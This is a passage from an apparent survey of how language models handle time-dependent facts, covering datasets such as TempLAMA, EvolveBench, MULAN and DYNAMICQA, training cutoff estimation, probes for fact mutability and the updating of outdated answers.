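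TempLAMA, the dated dataset by Dhingra and colleagues, keeps changeable relations and pairs each question with a year. They started with 482,000 Wikidata facts that had a start or end date after 2010, and whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages. After choosing nine relations, they took the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each and wrote one query for every year in which an object was valid. This produced 50,310 queries for the years 2010 to 2020:

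| Relation | Template | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | [subject] works for ___ | 9,049 |
| Sports team | [subject] plays for ___ | 9,033 |
| Position held | [subject] holds the position of ___ | 7,343 |
| Political party | [subject] is a member of the ___ | 7,324 |
| Head coach | ___ is the head coach of [subject] | 4,886 |
| Chairperson | ___ is the chair of [subject] | 4,190 |
| Head of government | ___ is the head of the government of [subject] | 4,125 |
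| Owner | [subject] is owned by ___ | 2,688 |
| University attended | [subject] attended ___ | 1,672 |

When several objects were valid in the same year, Dhingra and colleagues accepted all of them as correct answers. If Wikidata's dates were complete, the labels for Real Madrid's head coach would be Ancelotti and Benítez in 2015, and Zidane, Lopetegui and Solari in 2018. A model could be marked correct for 2018 by naming any of the three, without knowing who came first.

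Gaps in Wikidata can also produce wrong labels. If a start date was missing, Dhingra and colleagues assumed the fact had been true since the beginning of the period. A coach who arrived in 2016 but has no recorded start date would be labeled a correct answer for 2010.

#### Training with time stamps

Dhingra and colleagues also proposed a way to teach models when facts are true. They used one million news articles from each year and hid names and dates in the sentences, so that the model had to fill them in. Ordinary training gives the model only the sentence x and asks for the missing words y. They added the article's year t as a short text before the sentence, such as "year: 2014":

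P(y | x, t) = P(y | "year: t" followed by x)

Only 3.9% of the sentences mention a year between 2010 and 2018, so the added text supplies a date for almost all the others. The date is approximate, because an article from 2014 may describe something that happened in 1990.

They applied this method to a 737-million-parameter version of T5, a Google model that fills in missing text. The "temporal" model received the year, while the "uniform" model trained on the same articles without it. For the "yearly" system, they trained nine models, one for each year from 2010 to 2018. About one training example in a thousand was a TempLAMA query, which taught the models the format. These queries had different subjects from the test queries.

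The scores below are F1 values out of 100, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with a label. The baseline is a T5 model trained on Wikipedia and then on TempLAMA's training queries, but not on the news articles.

| Model | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without news | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Uniform | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Yearly | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Temporal | 29.6 | 22.2 |

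The news articles raised the score for 2010–18 by about ten points, and adding the year raised it by another 1.5. Over all eleven years, adding the year raised the score of a model with 11 billion parameters by about two points but did not help one with 110 million.

No model predicted the changes that happened after 2018. The temporal model did better on 2019–20 because it was more likely to repeat answers that were still correct. When updated with 10,000 further training steps on an equal mix of 2019 and older articles, it matched a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

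Dhingra and colleagues call the main weakness of undated training "averaging". The uniform model was trained on articles from all nine years without dates, and often gave the name most prominent over the whole period. It did well on answers that stayed the same for a long time, but worse than the year-specific models on those that lasted less than five years. For Real Madrid's coach in 2015, it answered Zidane, who was in charge of the reserve team that year, while the temporal model answered Ancelotti.

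These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their models are small and old, and today's models are trained on text that extends well beyond 2020, the last year in TempLAMA.

#### When the year gives the answer away

"Ancelotti" is a correct answer for 2015, but it doesn't show that the model has stored the dates of his term. The model may only have learned which names often appeared in football news that year. The temporal model also correctly named David Cameron as the head of the British government in 2011, but his name occurs in so many political articles from 2011 that the year and the country would be enough to suggest it.

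The problem is worse for probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from a model's activations whether Ancelotti or Zidane is the correct answer, using prompts about Real Madrid dated 2014 and 2017. The probe can succeed by detecting the year in the prompt, even if the model has learned nothing about the club.

One control is to remove the subject and ask only who was a head coach in 2014. If the model's answers or the probe's accuracy hardly change, they depend mostly on the year. Another is to include clubs that kept the same coach in both years. A probe that reads only the year will make mistakes on these clubs. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) instead varies the date given with a fact to test how robust the model's knowledge is.

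### Storing the holder timeline

A dataset can also store every holder with a start and end date. The scorer then looks up any answer to a question about date t in the timeline, with four possible results:

- correct, if the answer names someone who held the post on t
- outdated, if the person held it only before t, or held it both before and after but not on t
- too new, if the person held it only after t
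- made up, if the name isn't in the timeline

If a model is asked who coached Real Madrid on 1 November 2018, the correct answer is Solari, and Ancelotti, Benítez, Zidane and Lopetegui are outdated answers. Zidane had left five months earlier and would return four months later, so if the model answers "Zidane", it is unclear which of his terms influenced the answer.

#### EvolveBench

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of this kind, with 132 subjects and 1,640 questions. It covers the leaders of countries, the chief executives of companies, the heads of universities and international organisations, and the teams of athletes. Its timelines extend to 31 December 2024. It has no head-coach relation, but the same method would work for one.

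Most of EvolveBench's data come from Wikidata, but Zhu and colleagues had to correct much of it by hand. Wikidata's entries for footballers become chaotic when a player is on loan to another club, so the researchers used career data from Sofascore, a sports statistics site. They also added recent changes from Wikipedia. This manual checking helps explain why EvolveBench has 132 subjects, while TempLAMA has up to 1,000 for each relation.

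To test recall, Zhu and colleagues randomly picked one holder of a post and one day in that person's term. They asked who held the post on that day, or who held it from the first to the last day of the term. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, gave the exact name 72% of the time when asked about a day and 76% when asked about the whole term.

Because EvolveBench stores timelines, it can separate two kinds of error. These results are for questions about a single day:

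| Model | Correct (%) | Not in the timeline (%) | Another holder of the post (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 24.6 | 27.6 |

For all four models, slightly more than half of the wrong answers name someone who held the post at another time. The last column combines outdated answers with ones that are too new, so it doesn't show which are more common.

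Text in the prompt can increase such errors. When Zhu and colleagues added a passage about the latest holder to a question about an earlier date, GPT-4o's score fell from 72% to 57% and Phi-4's from 48% to 10%. Passages about a past holder lowered five models' scores on questions about the present by 18% on average, compared with 48% for passages about later holders on questions about earlier dates.

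#### Gaps, vacancies and famous offices

If a timeline leaves out a name, an outdated answer can be scored as made up. José Mourinho coached Real Madrid from 2010 to 2013, but the table at the start of this section begins with Ancelotti, so "Mourinho" would count as made up. Studies that report how often models invent names therefore need timelines that go back far enough to include the outdated names models give.

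A post can be vacant on a given date. Real Madrid dismissed Ancelotti on 25 May 2015 and appointed Benítez on 3 June, so the correct answer for 30 May is nobody. Zhu and colleagues accept "Unknown" for dates before a post existed and for a date in 2050. GPT-4o gave this answer at least 98% of the time in both cases, while Phi-4 gave it 96% of the time for 2050 but only 22% of the time for the early dates. The recall questions always use a date within someone's term, so they don't test vacancies.

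Exact dates, where the database has them, avoid TempLAMA's problem with posts that change holders mid-year. If the database gives only "2015" for both Ancelotti and Benítez, the scorer can't determine which of them was coach in May.

Dataset builders also tend to choose offices with well-documented timelines, which are likely to be the ones on which models score best. In EvolveBench, the models' average recall was 80% for national leaders, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for organisations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that detailed dates for the last three are scarce in public sources. National leaders account for 780 of the 1,640 questions, which raises the overall average considerably. It is 61% when the four domains are weighted by number of questions and 51% when they are weighted equally.

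### Using the answer at the model's own cutoff

All the labels so far are the same for every model. But a study of what a model has stored needs labels that match the model's effective cutoff, as explained earlier:

label(s, r, m) = F(s, r, c)

where F is the set of correct objects for subject s and relation r on a given date, as before, and c is the effective cutoff of model m. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Static Models, Dynamic World*, a survey of how models handle time, likewise classify questions partly by whether the answer can be reached from the model's parameters.

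Using the developer's stated cutoff for c would be simple, but it can be years too late.

#### Why stated and effective cutoffs differ

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define an effective cutoff for each source of text, such as Wikipedia. It is the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. To find it, they collected 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each version's perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

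perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here x_i is the i-th token of the page and n is the number of tokens. They averaged the values for each month after removing the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

For GPT-J and two other model families trained on the Pile, a public text collection, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, the lowest point was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

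This difference changes the head-coach label. Real Madrid's coach was Ancelotti in March 2023, the date of RedPajama's Wikipedia copy, but Zidane in mid-2019, the effective cutoff. If RedPajama outputs "Zidane", the answer is wrong by the first date and right by the second. For GPT-J, the label is Zidane on both dates.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for the gap. One is that much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and a crawl made in 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia pages from as early as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.

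The other reason is that developers' programs for removing duplicates miss many near-copies. One training set still contained two copies of a document that differed only in spacing. The developers of another, RefinedWeb, removed all pages from Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other websites remained. A model trained only on RefinedWeb best matched the version of Wikipedia from about January 2020.

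Duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff more recent. The Pile's creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier and less sharp effective cutoff.

Perplexity depends on the wording of whole pages, most of which is unrelated to the head coach. RedPajama could predict the 2019 wording best and still have learned about Ancelotti's return from the news. The method is also unreliable with only about 50 pages, so it can't give a cutoff for a single club. Cheng and colleagues advise treating an effective cutoff as a distribution over time rather than an exact date.

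#### What LLMLagBench measures

Computing perplexity requires a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only a model's answers. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. Pęzik and colleagues checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, on events that nobody could reliably have predicted. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

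A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agrees with the reference answer. A statistical method called changepoint detection then looks for dates after which the average rating drops. It can find several drops for the same model:

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Drops detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
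| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average rating was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to different phases of training. But 12 of the 35 models they tested, from nine companies, have their first drop in February 2023, and the training of all these models is very unlikely to have had a break in the same month by chance. Harder questions from that date on, or web data that the companies have in common, could also explain the pattern.

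A low rating can also reflect refusals rather than missing information, because companies train models to decline questions about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report refusal rates alongside the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47% of the questions from the middle period.

A model that can recall an event may still give outdated answers about lasting facts that the event changed. For example, it may correctly answer a question about Zidane's resignation in May 2018 and still name him when asked who the coach was in July of that year. LLMLagBench estimates how recent the events are that a model can recall, but the model's other answers may be less up to date.

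#### The cost of a separate label for each model

If each model has its own labels, two models can give different answers to the same question and both be right. Their scores measure how well each has learned the facts of its own period, not which is more useful today. Researchers also have to estimate a cutoff for every model, and an error of a few months can change many labels in relations such as head coach.

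A model's cutoff has to be estimated from evidence other than its answers to the facts being tested, such as Wikipedia versions or news events about different subjects. Suppose a model names Zidane as Real Madrid's coach, and a researcher concludes from this that its knowledge of the club ends before June 2021. The label is then Zidane, and the model's answer is correct by definition.

### Time-aware datasets compared

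The table also includes SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi's dataset described earlier, and WikiSpan, Cheng and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia versions. Only TempLAMA has a head-coach relation.

| Dataset | Relations | Date precision | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | no fixed list | whatever the question needs | question writers, with web pages as evidence | the one answer that can't change |
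| SituatedQA | no fixed list | varies | crowdworkers | current answer in February 2021, plus earlier ones |
| TempLAMA | nine | year | Wikidata, November 2020 | every object valid in that year |
| EvolveBench | national leader, chief executive, chairperson, university president, athlete's team | day | Wikidata, corrected from Wikipedia and Sofascore | holder on the date or during the term asked about |
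| WikiSpan | none (whole pages) | month | Wikipedia, 2016–23 | none; the best-predicted version gives the cutoff |
| LLMLagBench | none (news events) | day | news reports, 2021–25 | answer given in the news |

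## Do models represent that a fact can change?

A language model could name a former coach of Real Madrid as the current one and still represent that the coach can change. It could then add a date to its answer or search for a newer one. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues were the first to test directly whether models represent that a fact can change. They expected models to encode changeable facts differently from fixed ones and to accept new answers more easily for the changeable facts.

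### MULAN's three classes

Their dataset, MULAN, has 35 relations and about 47,000 queries, each combining a subject with a relation. They started from the relations in LAMA and TempLAMA and added more from Wikidata. For each relation, they wrote five differently worded templates and took up to 1,500 well-known subjects, measuring fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the subject.

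| Class | Relations | Queries | Average objects per query (lowest to highest relation) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable-1 | 12 | 17,000 | 1.0–1.3 | place of birth, native language, capital |
| Immutable-N | 10 | 13,000 | 1.4–25.9 | shares a border with, award received, citizenship |
| Mutable | 13 | 17,000 | 1.9–7.2 | head coach, sports team, employer |

Immutable-N is a control because, in the training text, a player's successive clubs look much like a country's several neighbours. If a model is less certain about the player's club than about his birthplace, the cause may be that the club question has more plausible answers. Comparing mutable relations with Immutable-N rules out this explanation, provided the two classes have similar numbers of objects. They match fairly well, with a median relation of 2.7 objects per query in Immutable-N and 2.6 in the mutable class, although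 diplomatic relations are an outlier with almost 26.

### Accuracy and confidence

Fierro and colleagues tested three models with seven billion parameters (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon) and a version of each further trained to follow instructions. They scored each answer by its F1 (word overlap) with the closest object in Wikidata, and used the probability of the answer's first token as the model's confidence. Each cell gives F1 out of 100, then confidence.

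| Model | Immutable-1 | Immutable-N | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 55 / 0.41 | 48 / 0.36 | 25 / 0.27 |
| Alpaca (from LLaMA) | 53 / 0.75 | 50 / 0.66 | 32 / 0.54 |
| Llama 2 | 59 / 0.55 | 51 / 0.41 | 27 / 0.28 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 56 / 0.88 | 51 / 0.83 | 32 / 0.79 |
| Falcon | 51 / 0.37 | 45 / 0.26 | 17 / 0.19 |
| Falcon Instruct | 48 / 0.48 | 45 / 0.39 | 24 / 0.28 |

All six models do worst on mutable facts and are least confident about them. Outdated labels can't be the main reason, because MULAN counts any holder listed in Wikidata, past or current, as correct. Gaps in Wikidata explain part of the difference. When Fierro and colleagues left out mutable queries with only one stored object, the scores rose by five to nine points but stayed well below those for the other classes.

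The number of possible answers also differs between the classes. The models scored between 2 and 11 on heads of government and between 86 and 93 on continents, but there are only a handful of continents. Falcon scored higher on positions held, which can change, than on places of death, which can't (45 compared with 8). The subjects of mutable relations are less famous, with pages in 65 Wikipedia editions on average, compared with 87 for Immutable-1 and 103 for Immutable-N.

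The difference in confidence is smaller in a larger, newer model. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Gemma 3, a family of Google models from 2025. The 12-billion-parameter version had nearly the same average confidence on Immutable-N (0.78) as on mutable facts (0.77), although its F1 scores were 42 and 26. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* also finds only a weak link between uncertainty and mutability. On 400 real user questions, half of them mutable, two measures of uncertainty had correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 with the mutability label across 11 models. Low confidence is therefore a poor sign that a model represents a fact as changeable.

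### A probe for mutability

To test whether the models represent that a fact can change, Fierro and colleagues filled the templates with both subject and object, ran the complete sentences through each model, and took the last layer's vector at the last token. They then trained linear probes to classify each fact as mutable or immutable from its vector, with separate probes for the comparisons with Immutable-1 and Immutable-N.

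Each probe was trained on three relations per class. For the first comparison, the mutable relations were head coach, head of government and work location, and the immutable ones were place of birth, native language and headquarters. Two more relations per class were used to choose the settings, and the rest formed the test set, so the probe had to generalise to relations it had not seen. Its accuracy was roughly 0.85 to 0.89 against Immutable-1 and 0.74 to 0.88 against Immutable-N, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 0.5.

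A probe might succeed because some templates contain words like "coach". Fierro and colleagues therefore trained a word-count classifier on the templates alone. It reached 0.64 against Immutable-1 and 0.60 against Immutable-N, so the probes must use more than the exact words. But this classifier treats "coach" and "manager" as unrelated, whereas a language model gives them similar vectors. A stricter baseline would represent the templates in a way that captures similarity in meaning.

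#### Description length

High accuracy can also come from a probe that has memorised its training examples, so Fierro and colleagues measured how easily the probe learns the labels. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have all the sentences, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next batch more briefly. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one to which it gives 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. The total is

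L = t₀ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y_j | x_j)

where t₀ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels (two here), and p(y_j | x_j) is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label of sentence j. The sum covers all later batches. A small total means that the probe needs few examples to predict the rest.

For LLaMA and Immutable-1, encoding 6,230 labels would take 6,230 bits without a probe, but it took 610 with one. As a control, Fierro and colleagues gave each relation a random label, so that all the headquarters sentences, for example, might be labeled mutable. Encoding these random labels took 4,880 bits. The real labels took fewer bits than the random ones for every model, although the gap was smaller for Alpaca and Immutable-N, at 453 bits versus 901.

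#### Frequency

Because mutable subjects are less famous, a probe could also succeed by detecting fame instead of mutability. To check this, Fierro and colleagues divided the test queries into ten bands by the number of Wikipedia editions that cover the subject. In one of the lower bands, with 964 Immutable-1 and 840 mutable queries, the probes got about 85% to 95% right, while a rule that calls all obscure subjects mutable would get 46%. The check is less convincing for well-known subjects when the probes compare Immutable-N with mutable queries. In a band with 995 Immutable-N and 639 mutable queries, accuracy fell as low as 65% for some models, and always answering "immutable" would give 61%.

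Fierro and colleagues conclude that models have an awareness of time that earlier studies, which relied on prompting, had missed.

### Mutability or the type of relation?

MULAN labels each relation as mutable or immutable, and every query takes the label of its relation. One sample query asks for the head coach of the tennis player Rafael Nadal. He retired in 2024, so the answer is now settled, but the query is still labelled mutable. So are queries about the clubs of retired footballers and the offices of dead politicians. The immutable classes include capital, headquarters, citizenship and twinned towns, all of which can change, as *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* points out for twinned towns. Three of these four were among the probes' training relations. A perfect detector of mutability would therefore be marked wrong on some MULAN queries.

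In the comparison with Immutable-1, the probe also learned from only six relations, and the roughly 35,000 test sentences come from only 15. Six relations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the real labels were the easiest of the ten to learn, this would happen by chance one time in ten. The random-label control shows that the division into mutable and immutable is natural for the models, but a division by subject matter would be natural too.

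One such division is by whether the answer is a person. The answer is a person, such as a coach or a chairperson, in seven of the 13 mutable relations. Among the 22 immutable relations, this is often true only of "named after". MULAN has no relation for a book's author or a person's mother, where the answer is a person but can't change. A probe that classified a sentence as mutable whenever its object was a person would be right for four of the eight mutable relations in the test set and for all the immutable ones, apart from some cases of "named after". Its average accuracy would be 0.67 to 0.73 against Immutable-1 and 0.69 against Immutable-N, which beats the word-count classifier without using any information about time. The actual probes did better than this, so they must also use something else, but that could be another feature of subject matter, such as whether the sentence is about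 a job.

Other work on model internals makes this reading plausible. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify which relation a sentence expresses, and found that they worked best on the outputs of individual attention heads. Success varied widely between relations and tended to be lower for those with many possible answers. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. Some of them respond to several relations. If "head coach" and "director or manager" share such neurons, a probe trained on the first could recognise the second without detecting that either can change.

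#### A test within one relation

A better test would keep the relation and wording fixed and vary only whether the fact can still change. For example, a researcher could use "The most recent club of [X] is [Y]" for active and retired footballers. The sentence is true in both cases, but only an active player's answer can change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* reports in its error analysis that a similar distinction was hard for a text classifier, because whether questions about a person had settled answers depended on whether that person was still alive.

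Retired players also differ from active ones in age and in the kind of text written about them. Adding birthplaces, which are settled for both groups, controls for this:

| Sentence | Active player | Retired player |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent club of [X] is [Y] | can change | settled |
| [X] was born in [Y] | settled | settled |

A probe that detects the type of relation will classify both sentences about clubs as mutable. A probe that detects retirement will separate active from retired players in the birthplace row too. Only a probe that detects mutability will single out the active players' clubs.

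Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) avoid part of MULAN's problem in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, though they study drift, meaning changes that have already happened. All four of their relations are changeable, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising that a relation is changeable. They also give identical inputs to models with different training cutoffs.

Even a probe that passed the test within one relation would show only that the information is present. Fierro and colleagues did not change any activations, so their work does not show whether models use this information when they answer.

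### Asking models directly

One can also ask a model whether a question's answer will change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* asked 12 models this about 1,270 questions in seven languages, after showing each model ten worked examples. Trained linguists labelled each question individually, so the labels don't depend on a relation scheme. The score is again called F1, but here it combines the share of each class's questions that a model finds with how often the model is right when it assigns that class, and weights the classes by size. Random guessing scores 0.637.

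A small classifier trained for the task scored highest, at 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.807 for GPT-4.1, and 0.366 for a version of Microsoft's Phi-3. A classifier trained on mutable and immutable examples from Wikidata, following MULAN, scored 0.340, so labels assigned by relation transferred badly to the questions people ask.

Most of the models can thus recognise changeable questions when asked, but this doesn't show that they take mutability into account when nobody asks. GPT-4o's use of web search is more direct evidence of that. When the researchers entered 400 questions into its web interface, its decision to search correlated with whether the answer could change (at least 0.66) more strongly than with any measure of uncertainty (at most 0.36). However, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to search for certain kinds of question, so this could reflect a rule about wording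 and topics as much as knowledge of the particular fact.

### Are changeable facts easier to update?

For their third test, Fierro and colleagues put a false fact in the prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match it. They selected facts for which a model had answered the query perfectly and with high confidence. They then replaced each fact's object with another from the same relation and used the prompt "Imagine that [altered fact]. Then, [query]". They counted an update as successful if the answer exactly matched the new object.

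| Model | Immutable-1 | Immutable-N | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Falcon | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Falcon Instruct | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Mutable facts were the easiest to update in four of the six models. Some of the samples are small because weak models answer perfectly on few facts. Falcon had only 136 facts, or about 45 per class, and at that size a difference between 0.45 and 0.61 could easily arise by chance. The result for Llama 2 Chat is much more reliable because it is based on 2,138 facts. Mutable facts were generally still easier to update among the most famous subjects.

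Marjanović and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with DYNAMICQA in the same year, finding static facts easier to update than temporal ones. The number of Wikidata edits was the strongest predictor of how far a passage shifted the model's answers in a regression that also included the fame of the subject and object and the model's uncertainty. More edits were associated with smaller shifts, but all the predictors together explained only 14% of the variation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026), a keynote by one of DYNAMICQA's creators, repeats the conclusion that regularly changing facts are harder to correct by supplying text.

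This disagreement matters for systems that look up documents before answering. They work least well on the facts that need updating most often if DYNAMICQA is right, and best on those facts if MULAN is right.

#### Each method on the other dataset

The two studies use different facts and different methods, so either could cause the disagreement. Dey and colleagues first repeated both studies and confirmed their results, then applied each method to the other dataset. To test MULAN's facts with DYNAMICQA's method, they took 2,500 facts per class, had Llama 3.3 70B write a Wikipedia-style passage for each fact, and replaced the object in the passage with a similar one. To test DYNAMICQA's facts with MULAN's method, they turned the questions into sentences to complete, with five wordings for each.

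Llama 2 Chat was tested in all four combinations. The figures are the share of passages whose answer the model newly adopted and the share of successful updates. Each cell gives the figure for fixed facts (static or Immutable-1) first, then the figure for changing facts (temporal or mutable).

| Dataset | Passage (DYNAMICQA's method) | "Imagine that" (MULAN's method) |
|---|---|---|
| DYNAMICQA | 73% / 58% | 44% / 27% |
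| MULAN | 70% / 80% | 39% / 52% |

Changing facts are harder to update in both cells of the first row and easier in both cells of the second. For this model, the result depends on the dataset, not the method. Results for the other models mostly follow the same pattern. On MULAN, DYNAMICQA's persuasion score was highest for mutable facts in all three models tested. On DYNAMICQA, MULAN's method was less successful on temporal facts in three of four models, while its success on the base version of Llama 2 was about equal for both classes (0.55 and 0.56).

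Dey and colleagues also corrected an error in DYNAMICQA's scoring code. When a model answered without a passage, the code compared its answer with both the right answer and the false substitute. The correction raises the models' accuracy without a passage from 9–13% to 17–23% on static facts, and from 7–10% to 12–18% on temporal ones. The models still do worse on temporal facts. The re-run reversed one result about disputed facts. Llama 2 and Mistral now adopted the passage's answer less often for disputed facts than for temporal ones.

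#### Gemma 3 at three sizes

To see whether model size matters, Dey and colleagues ran both studies on three versions of Gemma 3. On DYNAMICQA, all three adopted the passage's answer more often for static facts (71% to 74%) than for temporal ones (54% to 60%). On MULAN, the update success rates were less consistent:

| Gemma 3 version | Immutable-1 | Immutable-N | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.694 | 0.462 | 0.687 |
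| 4 billion | 0.377 | 0.244 | 0.474 |
| 12 billion | 0.438 | 0.321 | 0.437 |

Dey and colleagues describe mutable facts as harder to update than Immutable-1 facts in the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3. The differences are 0.007 and 0.001, so it is safer to call them ties. Either way, the Gemma 3 results don't support a general rule that mutable facts are easier to update than facts with a single fixed answer.

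Mutable facts do have higher update rates than Immutable-N facts at all three model sizes, but Immutable-N is a poor control here. If a prompt asks the model to imagine that France borders Peru, "Germany" is still a correct answer to what France borders. A new head coach, however, replaces the old one. With the passages, Llama 2 Chat repeated its original answer for 19% of the Immutable-N facts and for under 3% of the facts in each of the other classes. Update rates for Immutable-N may therefore be low only because the new object doesn't rule out the old one.

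### Why the definition matters

DYNAMICQA's temporal class consists of facts with more than one edit on Wikidata, even if the edits only corrected errors. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of these 2,495 facts (55%) have an edit count of exactly 2. Both classes draw on the same 16 relations, some of which do not change, such as a film's director. Many facts in the temporal class have therefore probably never changed.

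Marjanović and colleagues had noticed the conflict with MULAN and attributed it to MULAN's labels, which depend on the type of relation, whereas they had checked individual facts. Edit counts do belong to individual facts, but they record what editors did, and MULAN's labels have the opposite weakness. The two rules can disagree about the same fact, as these invented cases show:

| Fact | MULAN's rule | DYNAMICQA's rule | Can the answer still change? |
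|---|---|---|---|
| Club of a retired footballer, entry never edited | mutable | static | no |
| Director of an old film, entry corrected twice | immutable | temporal | no |
| First chairperson of a new company, entry never edited | mutable | static | yes |
| Capital of a country that has moved its capital, entry edited twice | immutable | temporal | yes |
| Head coach of a football club, entry edited often | mutable | temporal | yes |

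The rules agree only in the last row. In MULAN, comparing changing with fixed facts largely means comparing jobs and clubs with places and languages. In DYNAMICQA, it means comparing often-edited entries with rarely edited ones. Models may be more certain about the often-edited entries, and Dey and colleagues found slightly higher confidence on temporal than on static facts in all four models they tested with MULAN's method. Other research links higher confidence to stronger resistance to text in the prompt, so temporal facts could look harder to update even if none of them had ever changed.

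A dataset that records who held each position and when could avoid both problems. Within a single relation, such as head coach, researchers could compare clubs that have changed coach several times with clubs that have kept the same one, matching them by the model's confidence in its answer. Any remaining difference in how readily the model accepts a new name would be much harder to attribute to the type of relation or the habits of Wikidata's editors.

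## When a model gives an outdated answer, does it lack the new one?

A model that names Joachim Gauck as Germany's head of state may never have learned about his successor, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, or it may have learned about both men and still rank Gauck higher. In the first case, someone has to supply the newer answer through further training or a document in the prompt. In the second, a better question might be enough to get it.

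A dataset with a single stored answer can't separate absence from preference. If the gold label is Steinmeier, both cases count as the same error, and if it is Gauck, both count as correct. A researcher needs both names, the date of the handover, and two versions of the question, one without a date and one with a date in Steinmeier's term:

| Plain question | Question dated 2018 | Likely reading |
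|---|---|---|
| Gauck | Gauck | the newer answer is absent, or the date doesn't bring it out |
| Gauck | Steinmeier | the newer answer is available, but the model prefers the older one |
| Steinmeier | Steinmeier | the newer answer is available and preferred |
| Steinmeier | Gauck | the date misleads the model, or the answers are a near tie |

### A model from 2022 that answers as if it were 2019

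In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) showed that models often give answers from well before their training cutoff. They built TAQA from dated Wikipedia tables. It has 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They then compared each model's answers with the correct answers for every year. Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019.

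An outdated answer could mean that the model lacks the newer one. Cheng and colleagues found that much of a model's training text can be years older than its stated cutoff, so Llama 2 may have seen too little about 2022. To test whether it had learned newer answers, Zhao and colleagues trained it further on 5,000 TAQA questions with the answers for a target year. They gave no dates, and they chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer for that year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the extra training didn't supply their answers. The model's score against the 2022 answers still rose by up to 62% in relative terms. Training on answers from 2010 raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original.

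The models therefore gave some outdated answers even though they had newer ones. But other newer answers seem to have been missing, because the adjusted models always did better with a target year of 2021 than with 2022. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this in another version of the training. For each question, they sampled ten answers for 2022, then ten for 2021, and so on, until one matched the correct answer for its year. They trained the model to give that answer and name its year, so that it would use older knowledge where it had nothing newer.

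The 62% is an average gain over thousands of questions, so it doesn't show in which cases the model gives an outdated answer despite having learned a newer one. Finding those cases requires testing individual facts.

### Parametric temporal conflict

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, propose such a test. They call the second row of the table above parametric temporal conflict, "parametric" because both answers are stored in the model's parameters. For a question q, an older answer a_old, a newer answer a_new and a date cue c, a model has such a conflict if

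P(a_old | q) > P(a_new | q)

P(a_new | q, c) ≫ P(a_old | q, c)

The first inequality holds when the model gives the older answer a higher probability for a question with no date. The second requires the newer answer to be much more probable than the older one when the question has a date. In the experiments, however, the second condition is met if the newer answer is more probable by any amount.

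Hossain and colleagues compare names of different lengths by their average log-probability per token:

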